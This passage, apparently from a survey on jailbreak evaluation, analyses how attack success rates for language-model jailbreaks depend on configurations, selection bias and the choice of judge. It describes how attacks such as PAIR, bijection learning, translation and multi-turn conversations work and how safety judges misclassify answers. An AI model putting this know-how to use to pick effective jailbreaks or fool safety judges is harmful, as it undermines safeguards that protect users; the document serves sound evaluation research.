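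A better test would have used a setting where the success rate could still rise. Illegal activities was one of the categories in which HACA already succeeded on every request. Hate speech on VLGuard, where it succeeded on 64%, would have been more informative, as would a budget of one or two attempts. More requests would also have helped. Bringing $p$ below 0.05 requires at least six disagreements in the same direction, so at a rate of three per 50 requests, the test needed about 100.

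The layers were also added one at a time, in a fixed order. The structural layer is credited with 78 points and the semantic layer with 12, but the semantic layer was never tested alone. It might have reached 90% by itself, and adding it first would then have made the structural layer look nearly useless. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) avoided this problem by dividing role-play prompts into three components and testing all eight combinations on the same requests, keeping the wording and order of the remaining parts fixed. A component with little effect alone could become influential when the others were present, so a single number for a component's effect would have been misleading.

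HACA tests text strategies alone, image strategies alone, both and neither. Adding image strategies raised the success rate by 16 points without text strategies and by 6 points with them. Text strategies alone already reached 94%, which left only 6 points to gain, so the smaller increase doesn't show that images matter less once the text is disguised.

### Success rates for single strategies

The success rates that Zhao and colleagues report for single strategies are harder to interpret. In the slot for structural text strategies, they range from 41% to 69%. These rates don't reliably rank the strategies, because each attempt used six at once and the planner chose which ones to combine and on which requests. If the planner used a strategy mostly on easy requests, or usually paired it with a strong one, that strategy would have a high success rate regardless of its own effect.

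The order of attempts can have the same effect. Suppose strategies A and B each work 80% of the time on 50 easy requests and 20% of the time on 50 hard ones, and the planner always starts with A and turns to B only after a failure. A succeeds on 50 of its 100 attempts. B then faces the remaining 10 easy and 40 hard requests, and succeeds on 16 of 50. So A's rate is 50% and B's is 32%, even though the two strategies are equally good.

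Among the strategies with plenty of data, the ones the planner chose more often did not consistently do better. The semantic text strategy it used most succeeded in 43% of 421 attempts, while two others in the same slot succeeded in 62% of 367 attempts and 52% of 157. Zhao and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the strategies chosen more often consistently did better, and treat this as evidence that the planner chooses well. The pattern they describe comes largely from strategies the planner rarely used. One of these failed in all eight attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate as high as 32%.

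Thirteen of the 30 strategies appeared in fewer than 15 attempts, and six of those never appeared. The other 17 allow only 432 of the 15,625 combinations that HACA could have used. We can therefore infer little about most of the library from the planner's success.

The run with random selection would give a fairer ranking, because each strategy was tried on the same mix of requests and combined with the same mix of other strategies, on average. That run had about 162 attempts, with each strategy used in about 32 of them, so each rate would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a very good or very bad strategy, but not to rank 30 of them.

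### Variant sensitivity and union coverage

Most attacks have settings, such as the prompt template or the number of rounds. A configuration is one choice of all of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, object that papers tend to give only their best configuration's rate as the headline result, although the choice of configuration can change the rate greatly. They cite an attack on Claude 2 whose rate rose from 24% to 74% when its creators switched to another programming language.

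They propose two extra figures. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of configurations tested, $\mathcal{P}$ the set of requests, and $\mathcal{S}(v)$ the requests that configuration $v$ breaks. The *variant sensitivity measure* compares the best configuration with the average one, and *union coverage* is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks:

$$\mathrm{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}, \qquad \mathrm{UC} = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal{V}} \mathcal{S}(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

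VSM is 0 when all the configurations do equally well and near 1 when the best one does far better than the rest.

They measured both on 100 HarmBench requests with two attacks. In PAIR, an attacker model rewrites the prompt over several rounds based on the target's answers. They ran each of its three templates with one, two and three rounds, which gave nine configurations. *Bijection learning* teaches the target a made-up code through examples and then writes the request in that code. They varied how many letters the code leaves unchanged and how many examples the target sees, which gave 36 configurations.

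| Attack | Target | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | Union coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.43 | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.31 | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The mean, and so the VSM, depends on which configurations are included. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, much of the sensitivity comes from including runs of one and two rounds, which had fewer attempts. With three rounds for every template, the mean is 59% and the VSM falls from 0.43 to 0.14.

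The best "encoding" attack, a bijection learning configuration that reached 81% on Mistral-7B, did not encode anything. By Maple and colleagues' own definition, this configuration leaves all 26 letters unchanged. Huang, Li and Tang (2024), who invented bijection learning, note in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* that a code which changes no letters is plain text.

Six of the 36 configurations leave the letters unchanged, and their success rate on Mistral-7B averages 66%. The 30 that change letters average 6%, and the best of them reaches 28%. Maple and colleagues say the headline rate of 81% overstates typical performance by a factor of five, but that factor comes from averaging two different kinds of attack. Within the six plain-text configurations, the VSM is only 0.19, and those six alone break 95 of the 100 requests. The comparison doesn't include a rate for the requests without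 any attack, so it's unclear how much of the 81% is due to the attack.

The strongest objection they consider is that the best ASR is the right figure to report because it shows what an attacker can do. They accept that it's a valid summary of the strongest configuration, but answer that it leaves out the requests that only other configurations break. Their data also support another reply, since the configuration that broke 81% of requests on Mistral-7B broke 1% on Llama-3.1-8B. An attacker gets the best ASR only after finding the right settings for that model, and a high VSM indicates that this may take some searching.

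They also argue that the results papers already publish for several settings are not enough. The tables usually give one rate per configuration without showing which requests each one broke, so a reader can't work out how many requests were broken by at least one configuration. A file listing the outcome for every request under every configuration would solve this, and researchers who have run the tests already have the data. Testing every possible setting would be expensive, but they ask only that researchers report the ones they tried.

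### Whether the PAIR templates complement each other

Maple and colleagues argue that the templates are complementary because the union's success rate is so much higher than the best single template's. But the union's rate would also be higher if every success were due to luck. If you toss three coins for each of 100 requests, about 88 requests will get at least one head, even though no coin is better suited to any request than the others.

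A natural benchmark is the union one would expect if the templates succeeded independently. With three rounds, the templates had rates of 53%, 55% and 69% on Mistral-7B, so all three would fail on $0.47 \times 0.45 \times 0.31 \approx 6.6\%$ of requests, for a union of 93%. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

| Target | Rounds | Best template | Observed union | Union if independent |
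| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2 | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 75% | 93% | 96% |

The union is slightly below the independent figure in all six cases, so the templates tend to succeed on the same requests, most likely because some requests are easier than others. If each template specialised in requests that the others couldn't break, the union would be above the independent figure. Some specialisation is still possible, since variation in difficulty lowers the union and could hide it, but the published rates show no sign of it.

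The union also allows up to nine attempts on a request (three templates with three rounds each), while the best template had at most three. Limiting the union to one round per template gives it the same maximum of three. On Mistral-7B, this smaller union reaches 48%, and each of the three templates does better by itself over three rounds. On Qwen3-0.6B, it reaches 66%, compared with 75% for the best template. PAIR uses the target's answers to adapt between rounds, which may explain why staying with one template worked better than switching.

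Maple and colleagues ran each template only once, to separate the effect of the templates from that of repetition. This keeps repetition from affecting the individual rates, but it leaves the union without a control. A suitable control would run the best template three times from scratch, with three rounds each time. On Mistral-7B, independent runs could break up to 97% of the requests, while the figure would stay at 69% if the same requests succeeded every time. The union's observed rate of 88% lies between the two, so it doesn't show whether switching templates beats repeating one. A union of configurations is also a best-of-K rate, so it should have to beat the baseline that Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, which is repeating the plain request.

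Combining attacks doesn't always produce a high success rate. As a baseline for their own attack, bijection learning, Huang, Li and Tang pooled 11 older encoding attacks and counted a success if any of them worked. On 320 HarmBench requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the pool succeeded 20.9% of the time and bijection learning 86.3%. Bijection learning had a budget of 20 attempts against the pool's 11, but nine extra attempts don't easily explain so wide a gap.

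Union coverage still gives developers a useful list of requests that need attention, regardless of why each one succeeded. Anyone reporting it as a rate should also give the number of configurations and attempts, because adding a configuration can never lower the rate.

### Choosing and scoring on the same requests

The best ASR has a bias of its own when the same requests serve both to pick the best configuration and to report its rate. Suppose nine configurations all have a true rate of 60%. On 100 requests, each observed rate will typically be off by about five points, and if the errors are independent, the highest of the nine will average about 67%. In general, with $r_v$ for the true rate of configuration $v$ and $\hat r_v$ for the observed one,

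$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_v \hat r_v\right] \;\ge\; \max_v r_v$$

The highest measured success rate among several configurations tends to overstate that configuration's true rate, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. The bias is worst when many configurations have similar success rates near the top. It is smaller when all configurations are tested on the same requests, because an easy batch then raises every rate rather than favouring one configuration.

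*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias for public rankings of language models, where the competing models are the "configurations". On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first place with 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so a list of 100 requests would have a little over twice the bias of a comparable list of 500.

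Tuning the settings of one model has the same problem. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for better prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. The winner's score on the questions used to choose it was on average between 1.0 and 3.1 points above their reference value. Part of this gap is the ordinary difference between the best prompt and an average one rather than bias, because the reference value weights the shortlisted prompts almost equally. When they chose the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, the result was 0.2 to 1.8 points lower than the winner's score on the full set. This difference is probably closer to the size of the bias.

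The remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of requests and report its ASR on another. Each set is then smaller, so the choice is less reliable and the reported rate has a wider margin of error. Repeating the split many times and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision. For the PAIR templates on Mistral-7B, the correction would probably be small, because the best template was 14 points ahead of the next. The two best configurations of bijection learning on that model scored 81% and 80%, so chance could easily have determined which came first.

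*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared the configurations of each attack on about 15 development requests, kept the configurations with the highest ASR, and excluded the development requests from the reported results. On a single model, one run over 15 requests has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so the chosen configuration may often not have been the best. In those cases, the reported rates are fair estimates for the chosen configurations but understate what a more patient attacker could achieve.

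New requests also don't help if the model is the same. They compared configurations on three models and later included one of these, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, among the eight systems in the benchmark. This model had also helped write the prompts for one of the attacks. They noticed the overlap only after running the tests, and warn that the model may look more vulnerable, relative to the other seven, than it is.

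## How the choice of judge changes the rate

Different judges can produce very different attack success rates (ASRs) from the same answers, even when the requests, attempt budget and attack are fixed, because the ASR counts whatever the judge accepts. In one comparison, changing the judge reduced an attack's ASR from 96.0% to 2.7%, while in another it changed the top ASR by less than one percentage point.

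### What each kind of judge tests

The cheapest judge to run searches each answer for refusal phrases, such as apologies and statements that the model can't help, and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It costs almost nothing and always gives the same verdict on the same answer. But because it only checks for listed phrases, it counts a refusal worded differently as a success and harmful instructions that follow an apology as a failure.

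A trained classifier is a model fine-tuned on labelled examples to give an answer a category or a score. Those labels determine what it tests, and the people using it may never have seen them. The classifier that Nguyen and colleagues used was trained on pairs of answers in which people marked the one they preferred, considering both helpfulness and harmlessness. This is a different task from deciding whether an answer would help someone commit a crime.

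A general language model can also act as the judge if it gets a rubric, or written scoring instructions. Anyone can read the rubric to see what should count as a success, but the rubric doesn't show whether the model applies it correctly.

Researchers usually measure other kinds of judge against human labels. Human labellers are slow and expensive, the work exposes them to unpleasant material, and they don't always agree. In *Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Tan, Hu and Lee (2026) had two people label each of 2,869 answers and a third settle disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

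### StrongREJECT and the 1-to-5 scale

StrongREJECT is a widely used rubric that Souly and colleagues published in 2024. It has the judge answer three questions. Did the model refuse ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0)? How specific is the answer, from 1 to 5 ($s$)? How convincing is it, from 1 to 5 ($c$)? The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0 whatever else the answer contains, and a fully specific and convincing answer scores 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted a success when $z$ was above 0.5, which requires $s + c$ to be at least 7, for example a 3 and a 4.

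Under the rubric, the judge should "err on the side of giving higher scores" but treat an answer as a refusal if it has nothing relevant to the request or no specific information that would help. A rambling answer that meets either condition therefore counts as a refusal, even if the model never declines the request.

HACA's single score, from 1 to 5 with a threshold of 4, takes harm into account. The StrongREJECT formula has no term for harm. It assumes the request was harmful, so a specific and convincing answer to a harmless question gets the top score. It also has no term for correctness, so specific and convincing instructions can get the top score even if they don't work.

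Applied as written, the rules would treat some awkward answers like this:

| Answer | Refusal phrases | StrongREJECT | HACA's scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal in unusual words | success | failure | failure |
| The request, translated or repeated | success | failure | failure |
| Apology, then full harmful instructions | failure | success | success |
| Full answer to a harmless question | success | success | failure |

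A rubric's name isn't enough to identify the judge. Tan and colleagues also used a judge called StrongREJECT, but theirs had to play a malicious user and give one grade from 1 to 5 for how much the answer helped.

### Three judges and eight attacks

Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3-8B, using the same 50 AdvBench requests each time. They scored the results with a list of refusal phrases, with the classifier described above, and with the model Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT rubric. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the three models:

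| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | StrongREJECT rubric |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception (fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG (optimised characters) | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
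| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The translation attack ranks first with two of the judges and last with the third. It sends the request in four languages for which models have little training data, then translates the answers back into English. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request, apparently because the model treated translation as the task. These answers contain no refusal phrase, so the first judge counts them as successes.

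The classifier made the same mistake. It accepted 40 of Vicuna's 50 final answers, and if these were the 50 that Nguyen and colleagues read, at least 21 of the 40 were only translations.

The judges didn't always score the same answer, though. When an attack produced several answers to a request, the phrase list counted a success if any of them passed, the classifier scored one that another model had picked, and the rubric counted the highest score. Some of the gaps between the judges' rates may come from these differences. DeepInception gives a cleaner comparison because it produced only one answer per request. Its rate was 66.0% with the phrase list, 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the rubric, so the choice of judge alone moved the rate by as much as 66 points.

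The rubric can give a higher success rate than the phrase list, because an answer can contain a refusal phrase and still pass the rubric. When the attack put harmful examples in the prompt, Vicuna's rate was 40% with the phrase list and 44% with the rubric. That attack produced one answer per request, so this happened with at least two answers.

The choice of judge affected the order of the models less than the order of the attacks. With all three judges, Llama 2 had the lowest average success rate over the eight attacks and Vicuna had the highest. But Llama 2's average was 45%, 15% or 10%, depending on the judge.

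The gap also appears without any attack. In the test with 100 attempts at each unaltered request, Llama 2's ASR was 50% with the StrongREJECT rubric, 80% with the classifier, and 100% with the phrase list. The 100% means only that every request had at least one answer without a listed phrase, and some answers were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

None of this establishes that 2.7% is the true rate for the translation attack. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the individual answers, only their own informal reading, so they can't calculate how often each judge was wrong. Nobody has validated Qwen3-30B as a judge in this setting, and checks of the original StrongREJECT judge don't carry over to a different model. Nguyen and colleagues also say that their code for rescaling the scores and selecting answers still needs verification. They ran the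 test once, on three small open models and 50 requests.

Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which had the highest success rate when Qwen3-30B was the judge, with 100% on Vicuna. Perhaps a model is too lenient when it judges answers to its own prompts. But Qwen3-30B also guided the search in PAIR, which reached only 20.7%, so such a bias can't be large for every attack.

### Judges in a vulnerability scanner

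Many companies test their models with ready-made scanners, which come with their own judges. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined Garak, a popular open-source scanner. About 82% of Garak's judges are rules, such as a search for particular strings.

Researchers ran 25 of Garak's attack categories on Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini, with up to 100 prompts per category. Garak's own judge scored every answer, and so did the language model Grok-4.1, using a general rubric. Because both scored the same answers, any difference in scores came from the judges.

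Suppose that of $N$ answers, $b$ are successes only according to the first judge and $c$ only according to the second. The disagreement rate $D$ and the gap between the two success rates are then

$$D = \frac{b+c}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_1 - \mathrm{ASR}_2 = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

The ASR here is a rate per attempt. $D$ was above 5% in 22 of the 25 categories and above 50% in six. It ranged from 1.3% in the Continuation category to 97% in the Misleading category.

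To find out which judge was more accurate, Erez and colleagues had a third model, GPT-5.2, score the answers in the 22 categories. Grok-4.1 agreed with it 89% of the time, and Garak's judges agreed with it 72% of the time. In the malware category, the figures were 95% and 21%.

In Misleading, Garak's judge agreed with GPT-5.2 on 2% of the answers. A coin toss would agree about half the time, and reversing all of the Garak judge's verdicts would raise agreement to 98%. The disagreement seems to come from nearly opposite definitions of success rather than from random errors.

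Garak's rules were more accurate than Grok-4.1 in four categories. One of these categories tests whether a model reproduces text from its training data, and searching for a particular string is a sensible way to check that. A majority vote of Grok-4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 was 88.1% accurate, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone.

These accuracies depend on GPT-5.2's judgments being correct. In a check on 200 answers, it agreed with the only human annotator, the first author, 93% of the time. In 10 of its 14 errors, it wrongly counted an answer as a success.

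Erez and colleagues report that attack success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way depending on the judge. They calculated this range rather than observing it, by extending an interval around each of Grok-4.1's rates, in both directions, by the share of answers on which Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 disagreed ($D$). The formulas above show that the gap between two judges' rates can't exceed $D$ but can be much smaller. If each judge accepts 20 answers out of 100 that the other rejects, $D$ is 40% and the ASR is the same under both. The 33 points are therefore closer to a worst case, and even that is doubtful, because the same method would give about 40 points either way for a category called Topic, where agreement was 59.5%.

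Cost may explain why scanners still rely on rules, although using Grok-4.1 to judge every category added only $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing just the few worst rules cost 15 cents and raised accuracy from 72% to 82%.

### When the lower rate is the wrong one

The translation attack might suggest that a careful judge is one that reports a lower rate. *MultiBreak* is a counterexample. For this benchmark, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, created 10,389 text conversations that lead up to a harmful request over two to six turns. They scored five models with Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, and with GPT-4o-mini. With one attempt per conversation, the attack success rates were:

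| Target model | Llama Guard | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 83.3% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.1% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67.7% | 69.6% |

The DeepSeek model is the most vulnerable of the five according to one judge and the least vulnerable according to the other. The difference between the judges' rates can also go the other way. On CoSafe, an older set of conversations, GPT-4.1-mini had an ASR of 1.9% with Llama Guard as the judge and 55.2% with GPT-4o-mini.

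Song and colleagues then compared both judges with human labels on a sample of the answers. (The results table lists the second judge as GPT-4.1-mini, but the description of the experiment lists GPT-4o-mini.) On the DeepSeek model, the GPT judge matched the human labels only 13.4% of the time. It never marked a harmless answer as harmful, so all its errors were harmful answers it missed, and people must have labeled at least 86.6% of the sampled answers harmful. Llama Guard's rate of 83.3% was much closer to that figure than the GPT judge's 26.6%.

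Llama Guard was not a good judge of these answers. It marked 60% of the harmless ones as harmful, but so few were harmless that it still agreed with people 77% of the time. The same error rate would inflate the ASR far more on a safer model, which produces more harmless answers. On GPT-4.1-mini's answers, the GPT judge agreed with people 91% of the time, compared with 79% for Llama Guard.

Two newer judges also disagreed. On the DeepSeek model, the ASR was 73.5% with Qwen3Guard and 43.9% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. Agreement also depended on the subject. Qwen3Guard agreed with the GPT judge 91% of the time on financial crime, but only 22% on unlicensed legal or governance advice, where it is less obvious what counts as harm.

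Allowing more attempts can hide such disagreements. With ten attempts, the DeepSeek model's rates were 96.8% with Llama Guard and 77.9% with GPT-4o-mini. The gap shrank from 57 points to 19, mostly because the Llama Guard rate had little room left to rise.

### Multimodal tests in which the judges agreed

These large gaps all come from text-only tests, and some multimodal tests have found much smaller ones. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to create attacks in text and images, using a judge's scores as the reward. In their main test, they ran seven attack methods against GPT-4o on the 1,680 questions of MM-SafetyBench, with GPT-4o also acting as the judge. The results could be unreliable if the attacker had learned to exploit this judge, or if GPT-4o is a poor judge of its own answers.

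ByteDance's Seed 2.0 rescored the same answers with the same rubric. The attack success rate of the paper's own attack went from 82.02% to 81.13%, a difference of 15 answers. The rates for the other six methods changed by no more than 0.7 points, and the ranking of all seven stayed the same.

Two judges can give the same rate while disagreeing on individual answers. The VisCo attack had an ASR of 54.23% with both judges, yet its rate changed in all 13 categories, rising in seven and falling in six. At least 36 verdicts, only 2% of the total, must have differed and cancelled out. The number may be higher, because opposite changes within a category would also cancel out.

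In MMJailBench, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-5's scores with those of human experts. The ASR calculated from GPT-5's scores was 0.3 points higher. For the scores themselves, they report a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.97. Like Cohen's kappa, this corrects for chance agreement, but it also takes the size of a disagreement into account:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

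where $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which one judge gave score $i$ and the other score $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share one would expect by chance.

This measure squares the difference between scores, so it gives little weight to small disagreements, even those that change the verdict. With a threshold of 4, a 3 from one judge and a 4 from the other lead to different verdicts, as do a 1 and a 5, but the penalty is 1 for the first pair and 16 for the second. The small difference in ASR is somewhat reassuring, but errors in opposite directions could have cancelled out there too. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many answers the experts scored, or how agreement varied between models and types of attack.

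A cheaper judge, based on Qwen3-8B and trained to reproduce GPT-5's scores, gave an ASR within 0.4 points of GPT-5's. A small model can evidently replace a large one as judge once it has been trained on enough of the large model's scores, though it will also have learned the large model's mistakes.

### Comic strips and harmless requests

Tan and colleagues found much larger errors in another multimodal test. They put a goal into the last panel of a three-panel comic and asked 20 models to continue the story. Some goals were harmful, and others were harmless but on the same sensitive subjects. They judged the answers with StrongREJECT, the HarmBench classifier, and BeaverDam-7B, a smaller classifier. The table uses human labels to show how often each judge marked a harmless answer as harmful (false positives) and how often it failed to flag a harmful one (misses).

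| Judge | False positives, harmful goals | Misses, harmful goals | False positives, harmless goals | Misses, harmless goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 8.9% | 16.5% | 43.7% | 33.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 13.0% | 24.6% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| BeaverDam-7B | 10.8% | 18.9% | 8.9% | 51.1% |
| Majority vote | 10.0% | 18.3% | 23.4% | 42.2% |

On harmless goals, people labeled 45 of 1,435 answers harmful, while the judges' majority vote flagged 352. The vote wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless answers and missed 42% of the harmful ones, so about 26 of the 352 flagged answers were harmful.

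The 42% is uncertain because it comes from those 45 answers. Its 95% interval runs from 29% to 57%, and the true uncertainty is larger because all the answers come from just ten goals. The false positive rate is based on far more answers, but they come from the same ten goals.

The judges seem to have reacted to vocabulary. They flagged harmless answers that contained phrases like "adult-oriented platform" and missed a cheerful social media post that promoted a dangerous challenge.

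The judges' instructions may have contributed to the false positives on harmless goals. HarmBench's judge must decide whether the answer is an instance of a given behaviour, although the answer must also be harmful itself. StrongREJECT's judge must imagine that it is a malicious user and grade how helpful the answer was. Both sets of instructions more or less presuppose a harmful request. BeaverDam-7B, which receives only the question and the answer, had by far the fewest of these false positives. Three judges are too few to confirm this explanation.

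Researchers normally measure ASR on harmful requests, where the majority vote's errors were smaller (10% and 18%). But published lists also contain requests that break no rule, such as the one for tips on using dating apps. The judge's errors on those requests may be closer to those in the last two columns.

### What may explain the differences

The criterion for success probably affects the attack success rate more than the model that applies it. When Cui and colleagues changed the model but kept the rubric, the rates barely changed. In the other comparisons, changing the judge usually also changed what counted as a success. The evidence would be stronger if someone had used the same model to score one set of answers under several rubrics.

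How much the judge changes the rate also depends on the answers being judged. Most judges can recognise a plain refusal or a complete set of harmful instructions, so they mainly disagree about answers in between. Small, weak target models probably produce more answers that miss the point, like Vicuna's translations. MMJailBench's judge has a separate label for answers that merely copy the text in an image or repeat the prompt, which should keep it from counting them as successful attacks.

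Judges may also respond to style. In a side experiment, Nguyen and colleagues had three small models rate ordinary answers from 1 to 10, then rate the same answers rewritten in a fearful tone. The ratings fell by 0.44, 0.86 and 1.95 points. The models were rating general quality, so the result doesn't show that judges of harm have the same weakness. It could matter if they do, because many jailbreaks ask for a story or a dramatic tone.

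A more capable judge should help, and Grok-4.1 was more accurate than the smaller Phi-4 (89% against 82%). But capability alone isn't enough. GPT-4o-mini, a capable general model, missed most of the DeepSeek model's harmful answers, while Llama Guard, a specialised model with 8 billion parameters, caught most of them.

HACA's set-up resembles that of Cui and colleagues, with a strong general model as the judge, a scale from 1 to 5 and a threshold of 4. Replacing its judge, GPT-4.1, with another strong model would therefore probably change the 97.71% success rate on GPT-5 very little. A different rubric might change it more. Under Cui and colleagues' rubric, for example, an answer can get a 4 for containing prohibited content even if it doesn't directly do what the user asked. Two models that follow the same rubric can also make the same mistakes, and finding those requires human labels.

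## Measuring the judge's errors and correcting for them

People can measure a judge's error rates by labelling some of the answers it scored, then use those rates to estimate what the attack success rate (ASR) would have been with a perfect judge. The estimate can be good, but some correction methods move the ASR further from the truth.

### From error rates to a reported rate

The *true positive rate* (TPR), or recall, is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge marks as successes. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as successes. Take a test with one attempt per request, and let $\alpha$ be the true rate, meaning the share of answers that are truly harmful. The judge's successes come partly from these answers and partly from the remaining $1-\alpha$, so on average

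$$\mathrm{ASR} = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Most of a reported rate can come from the second term. In the comic-strip test with harmless goals, people found only 3.1% of the answers harmful, while the majority vote's rate was 24.5%. False positives made up all but about two percentage points of that rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that the same judge can make two equally safe models look different. In their example, both models have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. These figures and the two reported rates are enough to work out the error rates:

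| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Reported ASR | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes more false negatives (harmful answers marked harmless) than false positives (harmless answers marked harmful) on model A, and the reverse on model B. Its accuracy is the same on both models, which hides this difference because accuracy counts both kinds of error alike.

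Some evidence suggests that a judge's error rate depends on the model being attacked. Chouldechova and colleagues cite the creators of one attack, who noticed that both of their judges often misclassified one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. The error rate can also depend on the attack. Attacks that add strings of nonsense characters may make the target ramble, and some common judges count such answers as successes. Huang and colleagues had to filter out answers that contained only a special marker because their judge flagged them. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack, which they say studies rarely do.

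*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from FAR.AI, is one study that reports the judge's error rates by model. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer for compliance, for relevance and against a checklist of harmful content, and an attack counted as successful only if the answer passed all three. Against human labels on 600 answers, the judge had a false positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the harmful answers. It missed 11% in cybersecurity and 33% in biology, with no false positives in either field. An attack that truly worked on half of the requests in each field would therefore appear to work on 44% in cybersecurity and 33% in biology.

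When a judge misses successful attacks, a jailbreak also needs a higher true success rate to reach a given threshold. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a field. With their judge's overall error rates, a jailbreak would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to have a reported success rate of 75%. They acknowledge that they may have undercounted the jailbreaks found in their test.

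### Four judges and 596 answers

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on the 596 answers used to validate the HarmBench classifier. Three people labelled each answer, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small open language models given a short set of instructions.

Gao reports each judge's recall and its *precision*, which is the share of its successes that are truly harmful. The published counts imply that about 270 of the 596 answers were harmful, so it is possible to work out the ASR that each judge would have reported:

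| Judge | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Reported ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human majority | – | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 1% | 3% |

The classifier finds nearly all the harmful answers and overstates the attack success rate by about eight percentage points. The language models understate it, two of them drastically. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four judges, but using it would give a rate of 8% when 45% of the answers are harmful. Readers who saw only each judge's precision would think Qwen2.5-7B was the best choice.

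These language models are much smaller than the judges used in most current red-teaming. Gao also didn't tune their instructions, so the low recall may partly reflect how the instructions were worded. The classifier had an advantage too, because its creators assembled the answers. When Gao put harmless framing around harmful answers without changing the answers themselves, the language models reversed most of their correct verdicts, while the classifier rarely did.

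### Two ways to correct the rate

Gao suggests correcting for a judge that flags too many attacks as successful by multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. If 83.5% of the flagged successes are real, a reported ASR of 50% becomes about 42%.

The other correction solves the error formula for $\alpha$:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

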